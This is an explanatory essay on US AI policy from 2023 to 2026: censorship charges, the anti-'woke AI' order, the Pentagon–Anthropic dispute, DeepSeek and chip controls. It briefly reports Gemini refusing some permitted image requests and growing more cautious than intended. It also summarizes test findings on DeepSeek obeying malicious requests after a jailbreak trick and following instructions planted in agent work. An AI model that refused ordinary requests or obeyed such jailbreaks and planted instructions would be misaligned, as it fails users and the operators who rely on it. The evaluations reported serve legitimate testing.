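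The dates fit better with the view that Republicans already opposed the order. Within seven weeks of its signing, Trump, a conservative group and a House committee chair had all attacked it. Industry may still have helped shape their view. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023), Andreessen was talking to people in Washington about AI in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, and found that the conversations went differently once he brought up China. Technology lobbyists had also joined the campaign against the order by January 2024. Still, Republican opposition is enough to explain the repeal, though it does not explain why the new policy was about winning a race when Trump's original complaint was about censorship.

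Opponents of Biden's executive order on AI had different reasons to support its repeal. Conservatives disliked what they saw as its politics, business groups disliked its emergency powers, and investors feared a cartel. The Republican platform listed these complaints together. All of the groups could accept winning as a goal, and Horowitz recalled Trump saying at dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". They had not agreed on what to do about AI's dangers. Musk wanted mandatory safeguards, the draft order would have had industry run the evaluations, and Andreessen did not want the government to regulate the technology itself at all.

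## Why many conservatives associate AI safety with censorship and effective altruism

When Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order, he talked about censorship, although the order's most demanding rule concerned safety tests of powerful models. By 2025, many conservatives suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for controlling chatbot output. Many also suspected that it served effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk. The suspicion about censorship grew out of arguments over social media, while the one about effective altruism came from news reports on who was paying for AI advice in Washington.

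### From social media to chatbots

Conservatives had good evidence that Biden's officials had tried to influence social media companies. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their content policies by the end of 2021 in response to criticism from the administration. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, told the committee that officials had repeatedly pressed his staff to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong but said the company had made its own decisions to remove posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the pressure because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was responsible for the restrictions on their posts, and whether the officials broke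 the law remains unsettled.

Republicans in Congress then extended the charge to AI. A paper from the Senate Commerce Committee accused a federal cybersecurity agency of censoring social media and warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI next. Representative Harriet Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, attacked the National Science Foundation for giving universities and nonprofits multimillion-dollar grants to build AI tools that could censor speech "at scale". Some of the grants did pay for software to detect misinformation. The foundation replied that it did not censor anyone and that Congress had told it to fund research on deepfakes. A tool that flags false posts makes censorship easier, but a platform or an official still has to decide to use it that way.

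In December 2024 the staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on AI called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They documented that Biden's administration had asked companies to reduce bias and misleading output, had paid for research on misinformation, and was working with foreign governments that regulate online speech. Much of this was public policy, and Biden had announced some of it himself. The staff inferred from this that the government was trying to control AI to suppress free speech. They wanted officials to stay out of private companies' decisions about bias and misinformation, and they wanted Congress to avoid regulation that would give officials leverage over the companies.

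Conservatives based their case about social media censorship on private messages between officials and companies, and they had much less evidence of this kind for AI. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was still asking 16 technology companies for messages in which Biden's officials might have pressed them to censor AI output. The committee had shown that Biden wanted less biased AI, but not that his officials had dictated a model's answers.

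Google's AI model Gemini gave conservatives a more vivid example in February 2024. Users who asked it for pictures of historical figures got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, a female pope and American founders who were not white. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the model from generating images of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He also said the model had become far more cautious over time than intended.

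So Gemini's errors came from a deliberate but badly executed choice about race and sex. There is no public evidence that the government asked for it. OpenAI made a similar change to its own image generator in July 2022, more than a year before Biden's order, and announced it in a post titled "Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2". Conservatives who thought "safety" included the racial makeup of pictures were using the word as the companies did.

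None of this affects whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. The better conservative argument is that if the government can demand a company's safety tests because of biological weapons, it gains power over the company that a later official might use to influence speech. Biden made this worry more plausible by including "discriminatory outputs" in his definition of red-teaming. The worry is a reason to write narrow laws that cover weapons and cyberattacks but not speech, rather than a reason to oppose testing for weapons.

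### Donors, fellows and foreign influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of AI specialists who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. The foundation's main funder was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats. Two months later Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's AI order, including the reporting requirement.

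Horizon replied that it did not promote a policy agenda, and RAND said that sharing expertise with policymakers was its job. Outside groups have paid for scientific fellows in Congress for decades, so the arrangement was not unusual. Still, the reporting is good evidence that donors worried about catastrophic AI risk had bought substantial access, and that people they funded had shaped a federal rule.

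The early critics of this network, who were not mainly conservatives, included researchers who wanted Congress to deal with discrimination and other present harms and thought talk of extinction was a distraction. If effective altruists had been using catastrophic risk as a pretext for policing bias, these researchers should have been their allies.

Two weeks after the 2024 election, Cruz also raised foreign influence, targeting the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) excerpts the letter. FedScoop reported that Cruz wanted to know whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. GovAI said it was aware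 of the request.

Cruz had evidence that GovAI's staff had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers. They were about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, and American officials had cited GovAI several times in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. These facts might raise a question under the disclosure law, because a foreign nonprofit can itself count as a foreign interest. But they were not enough to support Cruz's larger claim that foreign nations were dictating American policy. He would have needed to show that a government directed GovAI's work, and much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, which is American.

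Cruz also warned that anyone who imported European AI policy would import its "censorship capabilities". The European Union had used its technology laws against Elon Musk's social network X over "misinformation". Cruz was applying a
complaint about content moderation to work on catastrophic risk. The San Francisco conference was about companies' plans for handling severe risks from their most advanced models, and the federal guidance was voluntary and mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. His evidence about speech came from a different body of law, and from the European Union, which Britain had left.

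Accusations of foreign influence continued after Biden left office. In July 2026 another Texas Republican, Rep. Lance Gooden, asked the Justice Department for a wider investigation, this time citing state-backed propaganda, foreign-linked nonprofits and obscure funding (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*).

### Sacks against Anthropic

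On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, about Clark's fear of where AI was heading. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. In another post he accused it of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California, combining the complaint about censorship with the one about effective altruists.

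Dario Amodei responded a week later. He listed the parts of Trump's AI program that Anthropic had supported and said he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He pointed out that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also defended SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed that September, on the grounds that it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

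Sacks was right that Anthropic warned the public about AI and lobbied for rules. The company also had ties to effective altruism, since its early investors included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder who was once the movement's most famous donor. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said she does not identify with the label.

The accusation of regulatory capture is weaker, because SB 53 put its main duties on the largest developers. A more careful version of the charge is that the law required little new work from Anthropic, which already published safety plans, and more from rivals of its size. That is possible, and would give Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law. But it does not make the company's fear of AI a pretext, because Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

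California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It does not regulate chatbots' politics, which is the concern behind the term "woke AI".

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump had already acted on the complaint about ideology by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). His first example of ideological bias was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, a clear reference to Gemini. He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI".

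Under the order, agencies may buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the developers follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", a model must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

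Trump's rules bind federal agencies directly, but they apply to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but had a duty not to buy biased ones. A company that breaks the terms of its contract gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

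The details came from the White House budget office, three weeks late, on December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
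- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

For sensitive uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can ask for more information, including the hidden instructions that steer the model, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

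The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that Trump was doing what he accused Biden of doing, using government power to influence what models tell people. But the government was buying these models, and a customer may choose a product that suits it. Biden's officials were not acting as customers when they complained about Facebook posts. Still, companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a company that retrains its model to win federal contracts may change the answers that the public gets.

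The principle of neutrality is also hard to apply evenly. Trump named only one ideology, DEI, and his definition of it includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an economist at the Labor Department asks a model why employers call back some applicants less often than others. The answer may have to mention unconscious bias to pass the test of truth-seeking, but that may also make it look like DEI. Vought eased the problem a little by dropping "such as DEI" when he restated the principle.

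The pressure on companies is fairly light. Trump allowed them to satisfy the second principle by disclosing the ideological judgments in their models, for instance by publishing their hidden instructions. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and doing little about existing contracts. Neither Trump nor Vought told companies to stop blocking requests for help with weapons. The administration's rules separated ideology from catastrophic risk more carefully than its allies' speeches and letters had.

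### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That separation broke down in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over an acceptable use policy, the first document Vought had told civilian agencies to request. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of the facts. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

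Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These are safety arguments in the ordinary sense and have nothing to do with race, sex or misinformation.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is essential and the other that it endangers national security.

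Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on March 3.

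### Ideology or control

Officials objected both to Anthropic's politics and to the control it wanted over military use of its technology, often in the same sentence. Trump complained that a woke company wanted to dictate how the military fights. In more formal settings, officials mostly objected to the control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a memorandum to justify the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it wanted an "approval role" in operations. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the dispute was over who would decide how the military could use Claude.

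A serious argument for the designation is that no commander would want to call a company for an exception in the middle of a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to do this, in real time, to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the designation on these grounds for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to a vendor of critical tools keeping control over lawful military uses.

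Concern about control is a good reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it does not explain why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not use it for payroll. It also does not explain why Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The technical part of Michael's case failed in court, where Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

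The breadth of the punishment is easier to explain as a response to Anthropic's politics and public criticism. Michael himself listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons, and Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. The complaint about "woke" AI had begun with pictures of popes, and Trump now extended it to a limit on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon probably refused the contract terms because it wanted control, and Trump and Hegseth probably went much further because they saw Anthropic as an ideological opponent.

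Not all conservatives agreed with him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute and from Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI action plan. Others on the right, such as Bannon, wanted more oversight of AI companies in general.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, 2026, and ruled against most of them on August 27. She held that the actions were retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing first, and that Hegseth had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic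 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation, concluding that financial harm to one company was outweighed by the risk of having judges manage military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 they upheld it, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson,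 also a Republican appointee, dissented.

The judges disagreed about what an official's distrust of a vendor can justify. Lin wanted a concrete reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Katsas thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. His reasoning would let an official exclude almost any AI company, because every large model is unpredictable and any official can say that he distrusts a vendor. Anthropic made a similar point on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

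Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's boycott remain blocked. As of November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

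## DeepSeek and the two lessons drawn from it

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released an AI model called V3 in late December 2024 and another called R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and within days commentators were citing DeepSeek both as a reason to loosen limits on chip sales to China and as a reason to tighten them.

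V3 was a general-purpose language model. To make R1, DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. R1 learned to reason through a problem in writing before answering it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that an early version reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The engineers fixed this by first training V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

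OpenAI had previewed its reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. R1 gave similar results, and anyone could download and run it. Users could also read R1's reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. NBC DFW reported that week that DeepSeek's app had gone to the top of Apple's App Store. This came two months after the U.S.-China commission cited estimates that Chinese models were one to two years behind, and more than two years after Biden restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

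### What $5.6 million paid for

V3 was also famously cheap to train. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), at an assumed rental price of $2 each.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
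| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, that works out to about 54 days for the main stage of training.

These figures are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can check the model's size, but they have to take the company's word for how much text it was trained on. The total was low for the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about eleven times as many, for comparable or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

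But $5.6 million is the price of one successful training run at rental rates. It leaves out earlier research, failed runs, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In his January 29, 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $40 million.

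Many people compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets, which ran into the billions. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By his account, V3 cost a good deal less than American models 7 to 10 months older and performed almost as well.

He also argued that V3 was no cheaper than anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 should have cost half as much as this trend implied because it was weaker than the American models. Together, these meant V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the previous year's American models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

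The result depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate the same calculation gives about $12 million, and V3 looks like a real advance. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and his estimate also allowed for better hardware, so the fourfold rate is reasonable. Either way, DeepSeek had probably trained V3 for several times less than a comparable American model cost, but not close to hundreds of times less.

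### The crash came after the order

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, put the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors apparently reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Amodei found the fall "baffling", because AI companies had always used savings from efficiency to train better models. The same day, Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

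The United States had begun shifting from safety to dominance before the DeepSeek crash, so DeepSeek did not cause the shift. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, four days before the crash, and had been promising to cancel Biden's order for more than a year.

V3 had been public for four weeks when Trump signed the order, and specialists had noticed it, so an adviser who followed the field could have had it in mind. But the order does not mention DeepSeek, and much of its main sentence dates from 2019. DeepSeek mostly made the new policy easier to defend. People who warned that China was catching up had relied on forecasts and old military contracts, and they could now also point to the most popular app in the country and a trillion-dollar loss.

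### Fewer rules or tighter controls

On the day of the crash, David Sacks drew a lesson about domestic rules, writing on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He said the order had hamstrung American AI companies without regard for whether China would do the same. Some of those companies soon cited DeepSeek in their own requests to the government.

DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that Biden's reporting requirement held back American AI companies. Sacks did not name a model that the requirement had delayed, and DeepSeek succeeded despite China's own strict rules on releasing models.

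The argument against export controls was better. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days after the crash, warned that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers who could not get enough computing power were learning to use it more efficiently, while American companies lost sales. V3's low chip count fits this account. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also treats V3 as evidence that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier.

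Amodei drew the opposite lesson, that the controls were working and needed tightening. If DeepSeek really had 50,000 chips, it was within a factor of two or three of the big American companies, and scarcity was not the main reason for its ingenuity. The reported stock was a mixture of three Nvidia chips:

- H100s, the best of the three, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek had were smuggled
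- H800s, which Nvidia could sell there until October 2023
- H20s, which were still legal and which Amodei wanted to ban

Without controls, he argued, DeepSeek would have had nothing but H100s. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

Amodei was more concerned about the AI he expected to arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything and require millions of chips. A company might hide a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips, but hiding a hundred billion dollars' worth would be much harder. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make their lead last by using it to build even better AI. Supporters of export controls could also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and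 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

DeepSeek's success could not settle the dispute over chip controls, because by Amodei's own account the company had bought many of its chips legally. It shows what good engineers can do with tens of thousands of chips, but gives little evidence of how they would manage once the controls cut them off. Both sides could also be right, since a shortage can teach engineers to be efficient and still limit what they build.

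Better evidence came in November 2026, when the Commerce Department began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI expected that losing this access entirely would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. This forecast comes from anonymous sources, but it supports Amodei's position.

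Amodei's essay also shows how far the argument had moved from safety to competition with China. He warned that an authoritarian government could gain a military advantage, and he did not discuss the safety rules that Sacks objected to. Although he and Sacks disagreed about the rules, both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

### The government's test of DeepSeek

Trump's action plan told CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, and published the results on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, they found that:

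- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 percent less, on average, than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
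- Software agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Yet two of these findings are about safety in the ordinary sense, and Lutnick was using them to make much the same argument as Biden, who said in 2024 that well-tested American AI would win customers. The same evaluation includes some evidence against that argument. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The growth was from a small base, and these were free downloads rather than sales, but weak safeguards had clearly not put everyone off.

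The finding on cost did not hold for DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) found was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### How far behind China is

CAISI estimated in the same evaluation that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

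DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public, which are harder for developers to prepare for. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

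CAISI is part of a government that wants to show American AI is ahead, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more", and that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

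Stanford's 2026 AI Index appears to contradict all this. Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7 percent. But a small difference in score can be a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds were roughly 12 times higher.

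Moonshot's Kimi K3 upset the estimates in July 2026. It beat the best American models at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third in the world on a general index that month but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. It was weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, and it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

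The best estimate for 2026 is therefore a gap of roughly seven or eight months across many kinds of task, and less for some tasks just after a strong Chinese release. This estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out any that American companies were holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

A six-week safety test would use up about a sixth of an eight-month lead if the developer stopped work during the test, but the developer could keep building its next model.

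### The copying allegations

Some of China's progress may come from distilling American models, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. Reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models were circulating by January 2025, though Amodei took no position on them in his essay. By July 2026, Anthropic was blaming unauthorized distillation for the shrinking gap and asking for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The American government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation".

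The accusers have an interest in making the charge, but there is some evidence from China too. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November 2026 release date for a new flagship model. The Business Times cited a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. If so, distillation had probably been helping Z.ai, though this does not prove that DeepSeek copied anything to make R1.

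Distillation also complicates the claim that any American delay helps China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separated what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. The more Chinese developers depend on distillation, the less they gain when an American company holds back a model for testing, because they need access to the model to distill it.

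## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025

Two weeks after DeepSeek's success shook American technology shares, Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's AI policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He spoke at the Grand Palais on February 11, 2025, during his first trip abroad as vice president. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the summit. A photograph published with Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) shows Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, listening in the audience. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke next. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing also attended the summit.

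The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had "AI Safety" in its title. There, 28 governments, including that of the United States, signed an agreement that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI models (Tech Brew, 2025). Vance began his Paris speech by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

### The four points

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes and made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He first said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide. He said the administration would make sure companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, with chips designed and made there. He welcomed other countries as partners but said they would need rules that encouraged AI instead of strangling it.

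Vance then warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and cited an estimate that more than half of the roughly $700 billion to be spent on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else, borrowing "little tech" from Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given startups that name.

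Vance complained that image generators had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He said American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. Trump made the same complaint about bias that July in his order against "woke AI".

Last, Vance called for a "pro-worker growth path". He expected AI to make workers more productive and so raise their wages. He said schools would teach students to supervise AI tools, and workers would have "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions.

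*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, predicted that the four points would shape the action plan Trump had ordered in January.

### The argument against safety rules

Vance scattered his case against safety rules across the speech. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a young technology, and restricting it now would stop its development.
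2. The companies that ask for safety rules are often the ones already ahead, and the rules protect them from competitors.
3. Countries win in AI by building things, such as power plants and chip factories.
4. Therefore governments should put building first and be suspicious of calls for safety rules.

The first premise is true of only some rules. A ban on training large models would stop their development, but Biden's reporting requirement did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Vance's only examples of harmful regulation were two European laws, on online content and personal data, and he did not name any AI safety rule that had held back a product.

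Ted Cruz had offered broader evidence in the Senate seven months earlier. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 percent larger, partly because Congress and the Clinton administration had left the early internet alone. Light regulation may well have helped, but the two economies also differ in population growth, energy prices and access to investment, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from regulation. It is even weaker evidence of the cost of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

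AI needs a lot of electricity and chips, and Vance had just complained that America's allies were closing factories and driving reliable power off their grids. But different people test models and build power plants, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had ordered both model tests and faster permits for power plants. The third premise counts against safety only if safety takes up time, money or political attention that building needs. Vance may have meant attention, since he said near the end that "focus matters", but he gave no example of a power plant or chip factory that worry about AI safety had delayed.

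That leaves a good deal of weight on the second premise, about who wants the rules.

### Do incumbents want regulation?

Vance had made this argument as a senator, four days before Trump picked him as his running mate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025) records a hearing on privacy and AI on July 11, 2024, where he said that heads of large technology companies often came to talk about AI's "terrible safety dangers" and to ask Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that such regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents" and make it harder for new companies to compete. The witness he was questioning, Morgan Reed of a trade group for app developers, agreed and called seeking regulation normal behavior for any company with a large compliance department.

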